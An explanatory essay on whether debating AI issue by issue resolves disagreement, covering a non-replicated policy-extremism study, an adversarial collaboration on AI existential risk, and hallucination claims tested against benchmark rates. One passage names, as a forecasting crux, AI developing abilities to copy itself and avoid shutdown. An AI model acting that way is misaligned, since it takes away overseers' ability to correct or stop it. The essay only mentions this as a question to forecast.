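People who favour debating AI issue by issue often hope that detail will make opponents less extreme. Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues tested a version of this idea in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (2013). They asked 198 Americans, recruited online, to rate how well they understood six policies, including a flat tax and a carbon emissions trading scheme. Each person then explained step by step how two of the policies would work, and rated their understanding again.

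Average understanding fell from 3.82 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale. Extremity was the distance, from 0 to 3, between a person's position and the middle of another seven-point scale. Among people who gave their position both before and after explaining, average extremity fell from 1.41 to 1.28. Some of them might have softened their answers because they felt they ought to after a poor explanation, so a second group gave their positions only after explaining. That group's average extremity was 1.19.

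In another experiment, with data from 112 people, some participants explained how a policy works and others listed their reasons for supporting or opposing it. Only those who explained the policy took more moderate positions. This would support debating AI issue by issue, because people arguing about whether AI is good mostly give reasons, while people discussing how a hospital checks its notes have to explain how the checking works. In a third experiment, explaining a policy also reduced donations to groups campaigning on it.

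The moderating effect has not replicated well. FORRT's *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists two replication attempts and marks both as failures. In the first, from 2021, Crawford and Ruscio ran the comparison of explanations and reasons twice, with 306 and 405 people, and the donation experiment once, with 343. They had preregistered all three studies, and none of the key effects was statistically significant. In the second, from 2023, Walker and colleagues found that people took more extreme positions when they set out their understanding of a policy.

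Sloman (2022), one of the original researchers, writes that several studies have confirmed the effect on people's sense of understanding, but that the effect on extremity is "not so robust", though he mentions one study that did reproduce it. These findings suggest that explaining a policy often shows people how little they understand it but seldom changes what they want. The participants in the original experiments wrote their explanations alone, with no opponent to answer, so the results are only indirect evidence about debates.

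### An experiment with structured disagreement on AI risk

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together on research meant to test their disagreement. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes one run by the Forecasting Research Institute on how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100.

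The institute recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about the risk. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting competitions, and the other two were experts in relevant subjects. All 11 concerned participants were experts, suggested by staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in the effective altruism movement. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, they read, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

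The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's mind. Most proposed cruxes concerned events before 2030, so that people could check them fairly soon. This is close to debating issue by issue, because it replaces one large question with several small ones.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
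| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people at over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

At the end, the concerned group's estimate was still more than 160 times the sceptics'. Many participants did not attribute even these small changes to the arguments they had heard. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

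One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap by about 1.2 points, or roughly 5%. Much-discussed near-term economic effects were not strong cruxes. The concerned group tended to give more weight to questions about progress in alignment research, the effort to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend, while the sceptics gave more weight to questions about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power.

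Much of the remaining disagreement came from broader assumptions. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of humans, a more intelligent species, had often led to the extinction of other species. They also placed more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. Answering a few questions about 2030 will do little to change these assumptions.

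The experiment had only 22 participants, and the institute chose them because they disagreed strongly, so few were likely to change sides. Their forecasts are also from 2023, and some might answer differently now. But the result is evidence against the idea that people will agree on a general question once they have discussed enough particular ones. It is less discouraging for debates about hallucination, because researchers can measure how often a chatbot gives the wrong dose without waiting until 2100.

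Agreement may also be the wrong measure of success. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects. The projects usually led to a deeper understanding of the problem, with no clear winner. The scholars said they took more work at the start than ordinary collaborations, but caused only minor personal conflicts and led to a more thoughtful debate after publication. Everyone in the sample had finished a project, so the survey leaves out any collaborations that broke down.

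Another advantage of particular questions is that someone can eventually score the answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked forecasts that 169 people had made in 2022. On 38 questions with known answers by mid-2025, experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall. This shows that disagreeing about the distant future need not make either side worse at predicting the next three years, but it gives no reason to prefer either group's view of 2100.

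### "No longer hallucinating"

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made a very general claim about hallucination in a CNBC television interview on 6 February 2026. The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang claims AI no longer hallucinates, apparently hallucinating himself* quotes him as saying, "AI became super useful, no longer hallucinating." The interview was mainly about whether technology companies were spending too much on data centres. Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Says AI Capital Spending Is Appropriate, Sustainable* (2026) reports that he defended the spending as appropriate and sustainable. Nvidia receives much of that money, so he had an interest in making AI sound reliable.

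Taken literally, Huang's claim is false, because a single invented reference from a current model is enough to refute it. He had earlier expected the problem to take several years and much more computing power to solve, according to ITdaily's *Jensen Huang*. The Decoder suggests that he may have meant "significantly less" or "rarely enough that it's barely noticeable". The first leaves the comparison period unspecified, the second leaves out who would notice, and nobody can check either without naming a task and a rate.

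The Decoder's reply also overstates some points. It treats hallucination as a by-product of building language models on probabilities, although a model can abstain from answering. It also suggests that without hallucinations, companies could fully automate legal advice and use AI-written code without review. But people would still have to check for other errors, such as an allergy missing from a clinical note.

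Either general verdict can be tested once it specifies the task, the error rate, the safeguard and the harm an uncaught error could do. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* contrasts Huang's remark with results from *HalluHard*, but also mentions much better results on the easier SimpleQA. The last row of the table describes a hypothetical case.

| Task | Error rate | Safeguard | Harm of an uncaught error |
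|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions, GPT-5 Thinking | At most 4.9% of questions | Web search | Often small, such as a wrong quiz answer |
| Hard questions that need sources, GPT-5.2 Thinking | 38% on average | Web search | Possibly a wrong treatment or a court penalty |
| The same hard questions, Claude Opus 4.5 | About 60% on average | None | The same |
| Recalling a forgotten film title | Perhaps 50% of suggestions | The user recognises the right one | A few wasted seconds |

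The first row supports a modest version of Huang's claim. GPT-5 Thinking answered 95.1% of SimpleQA correctly with search, and since about 3% of the test's own answers may be wrong, most of the remaining errors may come from the test rather than the model. The second row contradicts any version of the claim that covers law and medicine. The Decoder introduces the *HalluHard* results by saying that the best model is wrong "in nearly a third of all cases". That is also too general, because it leaves out how hard the questions are.

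All these models now have successors, so the rates are out of date, but the reason for stating the task hasn't changed. In November 2026, nine months after the interview, even the leading model on AA-Omniscience still gave wrong answers to about 5% of the questions.

### "Models cannot be trusted"

The opposite verdict is harder to test because "trusted" can mean several things. If the verdict means that any answer might be wrong, it is true, but it is also true of encyclopedias and doctors. If it means that models make too many mistakes to be worth using for anything, the film title in the table is a counterexample.

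A better interpretation is that users can't tell which answers are wrong. This is often true, but its consequences depend on the safeguard. A lawyer who asks for relevant cases and reads each one doesn't need to trust the model. It is useful to her if it saves more time in the search than the reading takes. For a patient who asks about a dose and has no way to check it, "don't trust the answer" is good advice even if the average error rate is low.

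"Cannot be trusted" can also be a sensible rule of thumb. A parent with five minutes to explain chatbots to a child can't go through a table of tasks and error rates. "Check anything important" is short, easy to remember and safe in most cases. But it is advice for people who lack better information, and a hospital that has tested a particular system on its own patients doesn't lack it.

### Disagreements that remain

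Restating the two verdicts settles part of the disagreement. An enthusiast thinking of SimpleQA and a critic thinking of *HalluHard* can both accept every figure in the table and see that they were talking about different tasks.

The software developer purplesyringa thinks in *"AI discourse" is a joke* that technical discussion of this kind will rarely change anyone's mind. In purplesyringa's view, everyone knows that models can produce bad code, but people disagree about whether that is acceptable. Someone who wants to reach the market first will accept more errors than someone who wants a product that works for years. Purplesyringa regards this as a conflict of moral values that no measurement can resolve.

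This is partly right, but people who share the same values can still disagree about how often a model fails, which they can test. Suppose a company saves $0.50 each time its chatbot answers a question instead of an employee. If 2% of the chatbot's answers are wrong and a safeguard catches half of those, 1% of its answers are uncaught errors. By the expected-loss calculation used in risk analysis, the chatbot is worth using if an uncaught error costs less than $50 on average.

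Two managers might accept all of these figures and still disagree. One counts only the $30 that the company refunds after a typical mistake, puts the expected loss at $0.30 per answer, and considers the chatbot worthwhile. The other adds $40 for the customer's wasted time, which raises the expected loss to $0.70. More testing would not settle whether the customer's time should count. Instead of arguing about whether the chatbot "can be trusted", they could ask the customers, or find a safeguard that catches enough errors to satisfy them both. If it caught 80% of the wrong answers, the second manager's expected loss from wrong answers would fall to $0.14 per answer.

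Shared costs and questions of power are harder to handle this way. The managers' calculation leaves out the electricity the model uses, the people who labelled its training data and the staff it replaces. A government could add some of these costs to the price through taxes or employment law. Even if every answer were correct, the government would still have to decide whether it wants a few companies to supply most of the answers people read.
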